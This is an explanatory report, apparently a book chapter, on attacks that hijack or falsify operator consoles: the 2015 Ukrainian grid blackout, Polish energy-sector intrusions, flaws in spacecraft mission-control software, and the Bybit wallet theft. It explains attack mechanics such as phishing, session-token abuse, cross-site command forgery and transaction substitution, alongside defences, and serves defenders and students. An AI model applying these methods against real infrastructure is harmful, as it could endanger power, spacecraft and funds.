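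Authorities can also find the transmitter and shut it down. Longo and colleagues proposed locating it from the alert data that aircraft already broadcast, and in simulations of the most plausible attack the median error was 855 metres. On the Washington data, the method narrowed the source to about 4.3 square kilometres using only two aircraft encounters. The alerts lasted three hours, and the method could have produced this result within an hour of the first one. The first few crews would still have had to respond without knowing whether the other aircraft was real.

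## The 2015 attack that took over Ukrainian grid operators' consoles

On 23 December 2015, attackers seized operators' consoles at three Ukrainian electricity companies and used them to cut power to about 225,000 customers. Some operators watched it happen on their screens. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) describes the incidents as the first publicly acknowledged cyber attacks to cause power cuts. SANS trains security specialists, and North American electricity companies use E-ISAC to share information about threats.

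### How an operator opens a breaker

A regional electricity company delivers power to homes and businesses through substations. Each substation has circuit breakers, which are large switches that cut the power when opened and restore it when closed. Devices called protection relays open breakers automatically when they detect a fault, such as a short circuit.

In the control room, the operator's console displays a diagram of the lines and breakers. To isolate a line for repair, she selects a breaker and clicks "open". The software sends the command over the company's control network to the substation, where a small converter passes it to older equipment that uses a different kind of connection. A controller there opens the breaker and reports its new position, and the symbol on her diagram changes. Engineers call this arrangement SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition).

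The substation equipment carries out any command that arrives from the right software through the right channel, with no way to verify who sent it. An operator can therefore control dozens of substations from one computer, and so can anyone else who controls that computer.

### Nine months of preparation

From March 2015, the attackers sent company staff emails with Word and Excel attachments. A pop-up encouraged the reader to enable macros, which are small programs inside a document, and doing so installed malware called BlackEnergy 3. If the attackers got in this way, the attack began when they tricked office staff into approving the macros, months before it reached a control room.

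SANS and E-ISAC believe the attackers then used the malware to record keystrokes and steal passwords. ICS-CERT, the US government's team for industrial control systems, was more cautious. Its report *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016) describes a link between the emails and the power cuts as probable but unconfirmed, and the method of stealing passwords as unknown.

With valid passwords, the attackers could log in through the companies' virtual private networks (VPNs), the encrypted connections that staff use for remote work. The VPNs apparently did not require a second proof of identity. The attackers stayed in the companies' networks for six months or more. Each of the three companies used a different control program, and the attackers learned to operate all three. They also prepared corrupted firmware, a device's built-in software, for the converters at the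 substations.

At one company, the attackers began by creating new accounts and giving them special privileges. ICS-CERT judged that monitoring would have revealed this weeks before the attack. The attackers had entered six organisations, only one of which followed the agency's recommended practices for monitoring control networks. That organisation was not among the three that lost power, but a single case can't show that monitoring was the reason.

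### The afternoon of 23 December

At about 3:35 p.m., the company Kyivoblenergo began to lose substations. The attacks on the three companies started within 30 minutes of each other. In most cases, the attackers took over an operator's computer with remote-access software that the company had installed. The operator's mouse and keyboard stopped working, but the screen stayed on, so the operator could watch the attackers open breakers. In other cases, the attackers ran the control software remotely and sent commands through the VPN.

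SANS and E-ISAC found that people had caused the power cuts by opening the breakers with the normal controls. They also found that none of the malware, which early news reports had blamed, could have caused the cuts alone.

The attackers also tried to slow the repair. They changed passwords and wiped computers with a program called KillDisk. They loaded the corrupted firmware onto converters at substations, so even an operator who regained her console could not have closed the breakers there remotely. Even the manufacturer could not repair the converters, and the companies had to replace them. At one company, the attackers scheduled the main data centre to lose power several hours later. At another, they disabled an internal telephone server, which cut off communication with regional offices and substations.

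Thousands of calls also flooded one company's call centre. SANS and E-ISAC concluded that the calls were probably meant to frustrate customers, but ICS-CERT reported that they hampered the company's coordination too. The flood blocked calls from customers, which are an independent check on which areas have lost power.

The reports differ on how many substations the attackers disconnected. SANS and E-ISAC give at least 27 across the three companies and suspect that the true number is higher. It must be, because Kyivoblenergo alone reported 30. ICS-CERT puts the number at more than 50.

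Kyivoblenergo's substations were off for three hours, and power returned everywhere within several hours. The outage was small for the country as a whole, but more than ten weeks later all three companies were still operating their networks under constraints.

ICS-CERT's account relies on interviews with staff at the six organisations, and its team could not independently review the technical evidence. SANS specialists had seen some of that evidence, including malware samples, and rated the attack as confirmed. In July 2021, CISA updated *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, the public version of the government alert, to attribute the attack to Russian state actors.

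### Why staff could restore power by hand

The companies recovered by switching to manual operation, in which people work the breakers at the substations. They had no plan for an attacker using their control system against them, but ICS-CERT credits their quick recovery to their experience of running the network by hand.

The agency warned that American infrastructure generally relies more on automation. An electricity company that automates its substations may lose the staff who know how to operate the breakers by hand, even if the breakers still allow it. Suppose 50 substations need a visit and each takes a crew an hour, including travel. Ten crews would finish in five hours, while two would need 25. The crews also need to know which breakers to close and in what order, because someone may be repairing a line that looks ready for power.

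Bainbridge's point about operators losing unused skills therefore applies to field crews too. This is a reason to keep enough trained staff and hold regular drills in which they run part of the network without the console. Remote control is still useful because it can restore power faster after an ordinary fault.

Manual operation also depends on intact equipment. It worked in Ukraine because the breakers were undamaged. If the attackers had destroyed transformers, crews could not have restored power by closing breakers by hand.

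### Seized controls and false readings

The Ukrainian operators knew at once that something was wrong, whereas Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, hid its effects from the operators of Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges. According to a short account in *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (Malikussaid and Sutiyo, 2025), Stuxnet gradually damaged the centrifuges by changing their speed, while replaying normal readings so that the operators' screens showed a stable process.

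An operator in this position may have working controls but no reason to use them, because nothing on her console shows that she needs to act. Her failure to act is an omission error, but she could not have avoided it using the console alone. The attack can continue until someone checks the screen against the actual state of the machine.

Attackers can also blank the screen. SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* assessed in January 2016 that the attackers had shown they could "blind system dispatchers" as well as change the state of the grid. A blank screen is less dangerous than a false one in one respect, because the operator knows she needs to find out what is happening some other way.

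| | Seized controls | Blank screen | False readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the console shows | A cursor moving by itself, breakers opening | Nothing, or old data | A normal process |
| Signs away from the console | Power cuts, calls from customers | Gauges and staff on site | Unusual noise, vibration or heat, machines that keep breaking |
| What the operator can do | Cut remote access, send crews | Send someone to look | Nothing, until another source contradicts the screen |

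An attack is harder to recognize when the attacker sends commands from another computer. The operator may see breakers opening on the diagram while her cursor stays still, which could look like a series of faults. Unplugging her computer would not help, because the commands do not pass through it. Staff would have to cut all of the control network's outside connections, which SANS and E-ISAC recommend rehearsing.

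An attacker could also combine the methods by opening a breaker while the diagram still shows it closed. The operator would then probably learn of the power cut from a telephone call.

### The Polish heat and power plant

On 29 December 2025, a decade after the Ukrainian attack, attackers struck Poland's energy sector during freezing weather. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national team that responds to cyber attacks, describes damage at 30 or more wind and solar farms. The attackers disabled the controllers that connect the farms' substations to the regional grid companies, so the companies could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely. The farms kept generating electricity, and analysts calculated that the Polish grid would have remained stable even if all of them had stopped.

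The attackers also tried to wipe computers at a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, but security software blocked the attempt. Help Net Security's *Poland's energy control systems were breached through exposed VPN access* (2026) reported that the attacks had failed to harm energy generation or distribution.

In August 2026, it emerged that one attack had done so. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes a smaller plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 residents. At about 7 a.m., the attackers stopped several industrial controllers and set passwords on them. A steam turbine and a water-treatment system shut down, interrupting the plant's combined production of heat and electricity. Staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, and no customer lost heat or power.

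Contractors were doing maintenance that day, and the plant at first assumed they had made a mistake. It reported the shutdown for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of similar events elsewhere. Its head, Marcin Dudek, said in Help Net Security's *Previously unseen entry vector used to breach Polish energy plant* (2026) that the hunt took three months.

Without that investigation, the plant would have recorded the compromised control system as a contractor's mistake. Industry figures for human error may include other attacks that nobody recognised. Industrial companies also make the opposite mistake, often finding unrelated malware after a breakdown and wrongly blaming it. For this reason, SANS specialists initially doubted that hackers had caused the Ukrainian power cuts.

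Resetting the controllers shortened the outage but erased their logs, which made the attack harder to reconstruct. The staff also began repairs at about 7:30 a.m., while the attackers remained in the network until after 10 and might have undone the work. Ideally, a plant that suspects an attack would cut outside connections and copy the logs before starting repairs, but few managers would leave a heating plant idle in December to preserve evidence.

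Sources link the attackers to Russia but differ on the group. The first Help Net Security article names Static Tundra, also known as Berserk Bear, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian-Linked Hackers Accessed Polish Power Plant OT Network Through Private APN* mentions an attribution to Sandworm, which works for the Russian state.

### Exposed consoles and exaggerated claims

Unlike the Ukrainian and Polish attacks, many others take little skill or preparation. Researchers have found security flaws even in spacecraft consoles, but the easiest targets are industrial consoles that anyone can reach over the internet, which often have a weak or factory-set password.

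In December 2025, the FBI, CISA, NSA and more than 20 partners issued *Pro-Russia hacktivists conduct opportunistic attacks against US and global critical infrastructure*, an advisory about pro-Russian groups that look for such consoles. According to the advisory, the groups have broken into water, food and energy facilities, where they change settings, clear alarms and change passwords to lock operators out. They often misunderstand the equipment and cannot predict what their changes will do.

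These groups want publicity and regularly make false or exaggerated claims. They post screen recordings of the consoles they enter and sometimes misidentify the victim. When a group claims to have switched off a console, the operators may have done so themselves in response. A recording of someone changing a number on a screen is fair evidence that they reached the console, but weak evidence that the operation of a pump or valve changed.

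The advisory confirms some physical damage. Victims most often report a temporary loss of view, which forces them to run the process by hand. The agencies knew of no injuries.

| Incident | Confirmed effect | Limits of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller Polish heat and power plant | Turbine and water treatment stopped | No customer lost heat or power |
| Polish wind and solar farms | Grid companies lost remote view and control | Generation continued |
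| Larger Polish heat and power plant | Attackers stole data and reached many computers | Security software blocked the wiping |
| Pro-Russian groups' attacks on exposed consoles | Temporary loss of view, with physical damage in some cases | No known injuries, many claims false or exaggerated |

### Separate networks and stronger logins

The most basic defence is to separate the control network from the office network, where staff open emails, to keep attackers away from the console. If the office only needs to see data from the grid, the company can use a data diode, an optical link that physically carries data in one direction. An intruder on the office network then cannot send commands through that link. A diode does not suit a company that needs to control equipment through the same connection.

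Companies can also be wrong about which networks are separate. The attackers in Poland entered a wind farm's network and through it reached a private mobile network that a grid company used to communicate with its equipment. That network's settings let any connected device contact any other, including a controller at the heat and power plant that still had its factory password. CERT Polska found that such settings were common in Poland and recommends that plants trust a private mobile network no more than any other outside connection.

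Strong login for remote access requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a physical device, so that a stolen password isn't enough. The Ukrainian operators lacked it, which helped the attackers, and the Polish wind and solar farms still lacked it ten years later. Even changing the factory password helps. At some Polish substations, the attackers wiped local consoles using a password set at installation, but they failed to damage consoles with a different password.

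ICS-CERT also recommends that operators control remote access and limit its duration, so that a connection exists only while someone on site allows it. This would have made a six-month intrusion much harder, but it also makes every connection an approval step, which an attacker might get past by social engineering.

Defences on the console itself are weaker once an attacker controls it. SANS and E-ISAC suggest having the software ask the operator to confirm a command, but an attacker who has taken over the mouse can click "yes". They also suggest letting each console operate only part of the network, which is better because an attacker who seizes one of five consoles might then reach 10 substations instead of 50.

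Another common measure is to let computers run only approved programs. ICS-CERT believes this would have stopped KillDisk from wiping the Ukrainian computers. This measure would not have prevented the blackout, because the attackers opened the breakers with software the companies had approved.

### Local control, protective devices and other sources of readings

If attackers reach the console, a switch at the substation can block remote commands so that the equipment responds only to the controls on site. The switch must be physical, because an attacker may be able to reverse a setting that software can change.

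Protective devices that the console cannot override limit the damage from a bad command, whoever sends it. For example, a separate device might stop a centrifuge that spins too fast, even if the main controller reports a normal speed. NÚKIB, the Czech cyber security agency, highlights a similar recommendation in the joint advisory to set safe ranges for values within the system. Those ranges must not be changeable from the console, because the pro-Russian groups have used consoles to try to change the upper and lower limits on equipment.

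A protection relay is also not an independent check if an attacker can disable it over the network. At two of the Polish sites, attackers logged in to relays through a factory-set account and deleted files the relays needed to work.

Working relays would not have prevented the power cuts in Ukraine either, because relays open breakers when the current is dangerous, and the attackers opened breakers that were carrying normal current. A rule that blocked the console from opening many breakers in quick succession might have slowed the attackers. But operators sometimes have to disconnect large areas quickly to save the rest of the grid, so they would need a way to override the rule from outside the console.

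False readings need a different defence, because the operator has to notice the problem before any switch or fallback can help. She needs measurements that reach her by another route. Suppose her console shows 40 megawatts leaving a substation, but separate meters further down the lines add up to 31. If the meters are accurate to about 1% and the lines normally lose 1 or 2 megawatts, at least one of the two sources is wrong, and she should send someone to look.

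Such a comparison fails if the attacker controls both sources. Meters that report through the same control network may show the same false readings. Telephones are a useful alternative, but the attackers in Ukraine disrupted those too, so a control room needs a backup such as radio. Having someone read a mechanical gauge on regular rounds is slower, but an attacker on the network cannot change what the gauge shows.

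## Security flaws in spacecraft control consoles

Satellite operators have only the commands they send and the telemetry they receive. They can't send a crew to check the equipment, as a power company can when it distrusts its consoles. Some operators now handle both commands and telemetry in an ordinary web browser, which exposes them to the same attacks as people who bank online. Since 2023, security researchers have found ways to send commands through these consoles without permission. They demonstrated the attacks on simulators and test installations rather than on flying spacecraft.

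### From the browser to the spacecraft

Suppose an operator wants to fire a satellite's thrusters. She picks the command on a web page, and her browser sends a request to a server that runs the mission-control software. The server should check that she has logged in and has permission to send the command. It then converts the command into the satellite's format and passes it to a ground station, which transmits it by radio. The satellite carries out the command, and telemetry travels back along the same path to her screen.

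A satellite may be able to check that a command came from its own control centre, but not who entered it. The console's server can check that a request carries the operator's login, but it can't tell whether the operator made the request. An attacker who controls the operator's browser can therefore send commands without attacking the radio link or breaking its encryption.

The connection to the ground station can also have flaws. *CVE-2026-60113*, published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), describes a flaw in software that connects a NASA toolkit to the Deep Space Network, the antennas NASA uses to communicate with distant spacecraft. Before an update in July 2026, anyone who could reach this software over a network could start or stop communication sessions and insert data into active links without a password.

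### VisionSpace's attacks on three consoles

*Burning, Trashing, Spacecraft Crashing* (Olchawa, Starcik and colleagues, 2025) lists 18 flaws in three open-source mission-control programs. The researchers, from the company VisionSpace, presented their findings at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. They had already reported many of the flaws, those in Yamcs and NASA's Open MCT, in 2023.

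| Program and version | Critical | High | Medium | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yamcs 5.8.6 | 1 | 1 | 6 | Running a script in the operator's browser, stealing her login session, deleting files |
| OpenC3 COSMOS 6.0.0 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Running an attacker's program on the server, login details written into the software |
| NASA Open MCT 3.1.0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Running a script in the user's browser |

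The Yamcs demonstration began with phishing, a deceptive message that gets someone to open a link or file. The attack also needed a flaw that let the attacker's script run inside the console's web page. NVD's *CVE-2023-45279* (2023), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes one such flaw. Yamcs let users upload custom telemetry displays, which could load a malicious script. When an operator opened the display from the telemetry menu, the script ran in her browser.

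When the operator logs in, the server gives her browser a session token, which the browser attaches to each later request to prove who she is. A script inside the console's page can also send requests, and the browser attaches the same token to them. If the script requests a thruster firing, the server receives what looks like an authorised operator's command and passes it on. The operator has not approved the command, and a confirmation prompt on the page would not stop it, because the script can send the request without opening the prompt. The server's log would probably name her as the sender, so investigators might at first blame her for a mistake.

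Cybersecurity Help's *Vulnerability identifier* describes another Yamcs flaw as clickjacking. An attacker hides one web page behind another, so that an operator who thinks she is clicking on something harmless actually clicks a button in the console. The attacker could use this to send commands.

In OpenC3 COSMOS, the attacker used phishing and a malicious script to run programs on the mission-control server. This is more serious than hijacking one operator's session, because the attacker no longer needs that operator to be logged in and might change what every operator sees. Tenable's *CVE-2025-28386* (2025) rates the severity of a flaw of this kind in COSMOS at 9.8 out of 10.

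Severity scores can understate the danger of a flaw in a console. CVELogic's *spaceapplications yamcs CVE Vulnerabilities* lists the flaw in Yamcs's custom displays at only 5.4. That score is reasonable for an ordinary website, where a malicious script might steal one user's data, but it doesn't reflect what the server is connected to, which in this case could be a satellite's thrusters.

### Whether the display hid an orbit change

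Red Hot Cyber's *Satellites Under Hackers' Control* (2025) reports that VisionSpace used Yamcs to fire a simulated satellite's engines and change its orbit, and that the change did not immediately appear on the operator's display. If so, the attack both took control of the simulated satellite and left the operator with a false reading.

The presentation slides confirm a phishing attack on Yamcs but do not mention an orbit change or a delay on the display. They also list eight flaws in Yamcs, while Red Hot Cyber counts five. The reported delay is therefore plausible but unconfirmed.

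An attacker could have caused a delay in two ways. A script that controls the console's page can change the numbers on it as well as send commands. The attacker could also have sent the command when no telemetry was arriving. If a satellite has five contacts a day with its main station, as Hitomi did, and each lasts about 11 minutes, operators see live data through that station for less than an hour a day. An attacker who could schedule a command for the other 23 hours would not need to falsify the numbers.

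Controllers could detect an orbit change by measuring the satellite's position with radar or another ground station, as long as the results don't reach them through the same console.

### The missing login in NASA's AIT-GUI

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory develops the AMMOS Instrument Toolkit (AIT), open-source software for sending commands to spacecraft and instruments and processing their telemetry. AIT-GUI is its browser-based console. OSV's *CVE-2026-60112* (2026), published on 29 July, reports that the console gave a valid session to anyone who requested one, without checking a password, and that person could then send commands.

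In August, *When the NASA Ground Station Has No Lock on the Door*, by the security company Cycode, described the console's lack of a login and three other flaws. The console accepted connections from every network its computer was on, regardless of the operator's settings. It also accepted commands that other websites sent through the operator's browser, and an attacker could make it run files from outside the folders meant for scripts and command sequences. Cycode noted that none of this required a new technique.

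The July flaw has a severity score of 9.3 and the August flaw 9.4, but the difference means little. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-60112* (2026) gives the July flaw 9.8 on an older version of the same scale.

According to *NASA Software AIT-GUI Allowed Spacecraft Commands Without any Login*, the two disclosures describe the same basic login flaw in the same file but list different versions as fixed. The July record lists version 2.5.1 as fixed, while Cycode lists 2.5.1 as vulnerable and 2.5.2, released on 12 August, as fixed. The article also reports that the security news site The Hacker News examined the code and found that both versions still gave a session to any visitor.

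NASA disputes that the fix is partial. It said it had "fully addressed this issue in version 2.5.2" and encouraged users to upgrade, according to a statement quoted in *NASA Ground-Control Software Flaw Could Allow Unauthorized Spacecraft Commands* (Fadelli, 2026). РБК-Украина's *Хакеры могли управлять космическими аппаратами NASA из-за критической уязвимости* also calls the fix partial, though it may be based on the same examination of the code.

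Version 2.5.2 closes the two easiest routes of attack. By default, it accepts connections only from the operator's own computer, and it rejects commands that come from another website. If The Hacker News is right, a mission that opens the console to its network so that several operators can share it would also let anyone else on that network send commands. Such a mission should put its own login in front of the console.

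When the flaw became public, engineers also could not get either fix by installing or upgrading AIT-GUI in the usual way. Python's standard package installer offered only version 2.4.1, from July 2023, which predated both fixes.

### Why a console limited to one computer was still exposed

The AIT-GUI console read but ignored a setting that should have restricted it to connections from the operator's own computer. Anyone on the same network could therefore connect unless a firewall stopped them, while an operator who had used the setting could reasonably have believed that her console was private.

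Even a firewall or a working setting would not have been enough, because the operator's browser runs on her own computer and can reach the console. If she opens a malicious website in another tab, the website can make her browser submit a form containing a command to the console. The firewall detects only her visit to a website, and the console receives the request from a computer it is set up to accept. Browsers let one website send a simple form to another without first checking whether the receiving site allows it. They normally prevent the malicious website from reading the reply, but only after they have sent the command.

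Cycode reproduced this attack with a real browser. Unlike in the script attack on Yamcs, the malicious code stays on a separate website, so a console can block the attack by checking where each request came from. It can also put a secret value in its own pages and reject any request without it. AIT-GUI had neither defence until version 2.5.2, and because it had no login, the attack did not require the operator to be logged in.

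The part of AIT that records incoming data had a similar weakness. GitLab's *CVE-2026-47731* (2026) describes how a malicious website could make a browser add data to files through that program, even if only the local computer could reach it. Developers may have left out logins because they expected these tools to run on closed networks, which would explain why INCIBE's *CVE-2026-72577* (2026) reports the same omission in the ground software for F Prime, NASA's open-source flight software. But a closed network is poor protection if a computer on it can also open outside websites.

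### How exposed real missions are

These flaws do not show that an attacker could have commanded any particular spacecraft. Neither AIT-GUI disclosure names a mission that used the software, and Fadelli found no public reports of anyone exploiting it. Mediasat's *В программном обеспечении NASA обнаружили критическую уязвимость, позволявшую управлять командами спутников* (2026) points out that the console can affect a spacecraft only if it is connected to the systems that send commands, and even then other protections may block the attack. A university, for example, might use the program only to test an instrument on a bench.

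Settings can also matter, so two missions running the same software version could face very different risks. GitLab's *CVE-2026-46562* (2026) describes a flaw that let an attacker run programs on a Yamcs server. If the mission had set up user accounts, the attacker needed one with permission to change the mission's database. Under the default settings, every guest had full powers, so no login was needed.

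Most of the published evidence concerns open-source programs because outsiders can read their code. Private software isn't necessarily safer, and VisionSpace's researchers ended their talk by asking what flaws it might contain. Finding flaws now takes less effort. Cycode's researcher used an AI tool to read the whole program and flag suspicious code, then confirmed each problem by hand.

Urgent Communications' *How hackers can hijack a satellite* reports that Russian hackers caused an outage of Viasat's internet service in Ukraine on the day of the 2022 invasion. This is the best-known attack on a satellite company. It cut off customers but did not involve spacecraft commands or a takeover of mission control.

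NASA's inspector general reported in 2019 that an intruder had stolen about 500 megabytes of data from a mission system at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). Johnson Space Center temporarily disconnected from a shared JPL gateway because it feared the intruder could reach its mission systems. In 2011, a US congressional commission reported that someone had interfered with NASA's Terra satellite twice in 2008 and completed every step needed to command it, but had sent no commands. Neither report describes an attacker using an operator's console to command a spacecraft.

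### What link encryption can and cannot stop

NASA's Space System Protection Standard, NASA-STD-1006, generally requires missions to encrypt the commands they send. Encryption stops outsiders from reading commands and, combined with authentication, is a strong defence against an attacker with their own antenna. VisionSpace also demonstrated such an attack, using a rogue ground station to take control of cFS, NASA's open-source flight software. A spacecraft that correctly authenticated its commands should have rejected the rogue station's signals.

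*NASA spacecraft were vulnerable to hacking for 3 years and nobody knew* describes a flaw in CryptoLib, a library that NASA uses to protect communications between spacecraft and the ground. An attacker with an operator's stolen credentials could have exploited the flaw to insert commands. The researchers who found it suggested that an attacker could steal the credentials through phishing or an infected USB drive.

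Even perfect encryption would not stop a bad command from a trusted console. As Bailey and Tinney (2026) write in *SpaceCOP*, "a valid command can still be malicious." The paper shows the encryption equipment between the ground computers and the antenna. A command that a malicious script sends through the operator's browser reaches this equipment the same way as one the operator sends. The equipment encrypts it, and the spacecraft correctly confirms that it came from mission control.

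### Approving commands on another device

A mission can limit the damage by giving each operator permission for only the commands her job requires. If the person who monitors a camera cannot fire the thrusters, an attacker who phishes her can't fire them either. This does not protect the accounts of the few people who are allowed to fire the thrusters.

A mission could require a second person to approve operators' commands on a separate device. The device would display the exact command, including its numbers, and the approver would sign it with a key stored on the device. If an attacker then changed even one number, the signature would no longer match. The table compares this measure with two simpler ones.

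| Attack | Login | Check on which website sent the request | Signed approval on a separate device |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger connects to the console | Stops it | Does not stop it | Stops it unless the approver agrees |
| A malicious website uses the operator's browser | Not if she is already logged in | Stops it | Stops it unless the approver agrees |
| A malicious script runs in the console's page | Does not stop it | Does not stop it | Stops it unless the approver agrees |
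| An attacker takes over the server | Does not stop it | Does not stop it | Works only if equipment beyond the server checks the signature |

The last row matters because of the attack on OpenC3 COSMOS. If the mission-control server checked the signature, an attacker who had taken over the server could skip the check, so the encryption equipment or the spacecraft would have to check the signature instead. The approver's device would also have to decode the command itself, since a compromised server could describe a dangerous command as harmless.

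Requiring two people for every command would slow routine work and teach approvers to agree without reading. Two-person approval makes more sense for a short list of actions, such as firing thrusters, leaving safe mode, changing encryption keys and turning off protections. The list should also include changes to stored settings, because the changes that destroyed Hitomi looked harmless when operators sent them. In an emergency, a second approver might not be available before a short contact ends, so the mission would need a command that one person can send alone to put the spacecraft into a tested safe mode.

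### Limits on board the spacecraft

The last place to stop a bad command is on the spacecraft, where software can reject it no matter who sent it. For example, the software could refuse to fire the thrusters outside a planned period. It could also cap each firing at 10 seconds, but an attacker could still use 200 seconds' worth of fuel by sending 20 commands, so the software should also limit total firing time per day. Changing these limits should require a different key from sending ordinary commands.

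Fixed limits cannot catch every dangerous command, because a command that is safe in one phase of a mission may be catastrophic in another. Bailey and Tinney's SpaceCOP, a program that runs on the spacecraft, monitors for unusual behaviour, such as a valid command at an unexpected time. It can keep monitoring between contacts with the ground, when nobody there would see an attack. Spacecraft also follow more predictable routines than office computers, which should make unusual behaviour easier to detect.

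SpaceCOP currently raises alerts but does not block commands. Bailey and Tinney want spacecraft to respond automatically because an attack can take effect before an operator can act, but they acknowledge that each mission must first decide how much risk to accept from automatic blocking. Both work for The Aerospace Corporation, which developed SpaceCOP, and their presentation does not include its detection or false alarm rates.

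Software trained only on normal operations could mistake an unplanned thruster firing to avoid debris for an attack and block it. Controllers would therefore need a way to override the block with a key that they keep off the everyday console.

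## The Bybit theft and the transaction its approvers did not see

On 21 February 2025, three executives at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, signed control of a company account over to hackers while approving what looked like a routine transfer between two of the company's accounts. The hackers emptied the account of about $1.5 billion. They had used a script on a web page to get the executives to approve a real and irreversible action, whereas researchers have tried malicious scripts in spacecraft consoles only on simulators and test installations.

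### A wallet that needs three signatures

Ether is the currency of Ethereum, a network of computers that keeps a public record of payments. The network also runs programs that can hold ether and pay it out according to fixed rules. Bybit kept a large reserve in one such program, called a multisignature wallet. The wallet automatically carried out any transaction that three people on its authorised list had signed. No bank could refuse or reverse the payment.

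Bybit's signers used hardware wallets, small devices with their own screens that store a secret key and sign transactions with it, so the key never has to be on a computer that hackers might reach. Bybit organised the signing through a free website from the software developer Safe. One signer proposed a transaction there and approved it on the device, and the website then displayed it to the others. Once a transaction has enough signatures, anyone can submit it to Ethereum, because Bybit's wallet there checks only the signatures.

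Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025) reports that no single person at Bybit could make such a transfer. That rule protected the company against a dishonest employee or a stolen key, but not against a website that misled every signer at once.

### From a developer's laptop to the approval website

The attack began with a break-in at Safe on 4 February, according to findings by Safe and the security company Mandiant quoted in The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). The hackers took over the laptop of a developer who was one of very few staff with high-level access. They used the developer's active login sessions to enter Safe's cloud systems without passing the second login check, and timed their work to fit the developer's schedule. Elastic's *Bit ByBit* adds that they tried and failed to register their own device for that check.

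On 18 February, the hackers placed two of their own programs on Ethereum. The next day they added a malicious script to Safe's website. Ledger Insights reports that other customers loaded the same script, but it acted only when Bybit was about to move money out of its reserve.

Two minutes after the theft, the hackers removed the script. Sikder's *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (2025) reports that investigators still found it in stored copies of the web page. Bybit's two forensic firms found no sign of a break-in at Bybit. Bybit was paying the firms, but the Safe Ecosystem Foundation also published a statement blaming a compromised machine at Safe. That statement is fairly strong evidence because it was an embarrassing admission. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea but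 does not explain how the hackers got in.

The attackers probably got in by deceiving the developer. Safe's investigators think the developer downloaded a software project whose name suggested a stock-investment simulator, "likely via a social engineering attack". The project contacted a domain registered only two days earlier. The same North Korean group had previously approached developers on Telegram and persuaded them to help fix similar projects. Weiss (2025) reports in *How North Korea cracked Bybit’s crypto safe to steal $1.5 billion* that Stefan George, one of the original developers of Safe's technology, also called it a likely phishing attack.

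Few traces remain on the laptop because the hackers deleted their malware and the command history. heise online's *Billion-dollar coup* reports that files for the project remained in the Downloads folder, which it calls a possible indication of social engineering. The files suggest that the developer saved the project, but they don't show who offered it or what was said. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* presents social engineering as established, which goes further than Safe's own findings. The deception of Bybit's executives is much better documented, because the script that deceived them was public.

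### What the website and the devices displayed

Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, worked out what the script did. When a Bybit signer was about to approve a transfer, the script saved a copy of the genuine transaction and sent a different one to the signing device. After the signer approved it, the script restored the genuine details and attached the signature for the false ones. The remaining signers therefore probably saw the intended transfer on the website too.

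| Part of the transaction | Routine transfer of ether | What the executives signed |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Another Bybit wallet | A program the hackers had written |
| Amount of ether | The sum to be moved | 0 |
| Operation | 0 (an ordinary call) | 1 (a "delegatecall") |
| Attached data | None | An instruction labelled "transfer" |

The change from 0 to 1 made the theft possible by turning an ordinary call into a delegatecall. In an ordinary call, the wallet sends money or a request to another program, which cannot alter the wallet's records. In a delegatecall, the wallet runs the other program's code as if it were its own, so that code can rewrite the wallet's records. One of those records is the address of a separate program containing the wallet's rules, including the rule requiring three signatures. The hackers' "transfer" instruction replaced that address with the address of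 their own program, and moved no money itself. Their program could then empty the wallet without further signatures.

The website showed the intended transfer, but the signing devices received the false one, so the signers could have noticed it only on the devices' screens. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, signed last. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, he said in a livestream soon afterwards that the website had looked correct and that he had not checked the transaction on his device before signing.

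Checking might not have helped him much. Rivas and colleagues reconstructed what a device could have displayed. Some devices can list the parts of a transaction, but they show the attached data as a long string of letters and digits because the display standard does not decode an instruction nested inside another. Other devices cannot even list the parts, so the signer has to approve something unreadable, which security specialists call blind signing.

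A signer who knew what to look for could have noticed the zero amount or the operation number, 1, which indicates a delegatecall. But Bybit had made a legitimate delegatecall in January to move another kind of token, so the number did not prove that anything was wrong. The label "transfer" made the instruction look even more ordinary.

Other cryptocurrency users have similar trouble. In *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, Qin and Duan (2026) showed simulated signing requests to 30 people, most of whom had used wallets for more than a year. Twelve said they would sign a phishing request, and 13 said they would sign an ordinary request to spend money. The participants barely distinguished between the two, although a study with so few people and no money at stake can't give a reliable error rate. In a separate survey of 50 people, 64% mainly trusted a familiar interface or brand, while 32% relied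 on contract data they could verify.

### Why three approvers gave little protection

All three executives judged the transfer from the same false web page, so if it convinced one of them, it would probably convince the others. For much the same reason, having a second person did not help the student pairs who shared an automated aid.

Any one of the three executives could still have stopped the theft by refusing to sign. If each had independently run a check that exposes such fraud one time in four, there would have been about a 58% chance that at least one of them caught it (1 − 0.75³). Making one person responsible for running that check on every transfer would therefore help more than adding a fourth signer who looks at the same page as the others.

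In October 2024, hackers had used the same kind of attack to steal about $50 million from the cryptocurrency company Radiant Capital. CertiK reports that they impersonated a former contractor and sent a file containing malware. The malware made the signers' screens show legitimate transactions while their signing devices received malicious ones. The Radiant hackers had to compromise several people's computers, whereas at Safe one developer's laptop gave access to the website that all of Bybit's signers used. In *Demystifying the North Korean Threat*, samczsun recalls that investigators of the Bybit theft first suspected another attack on the signers' own computers.

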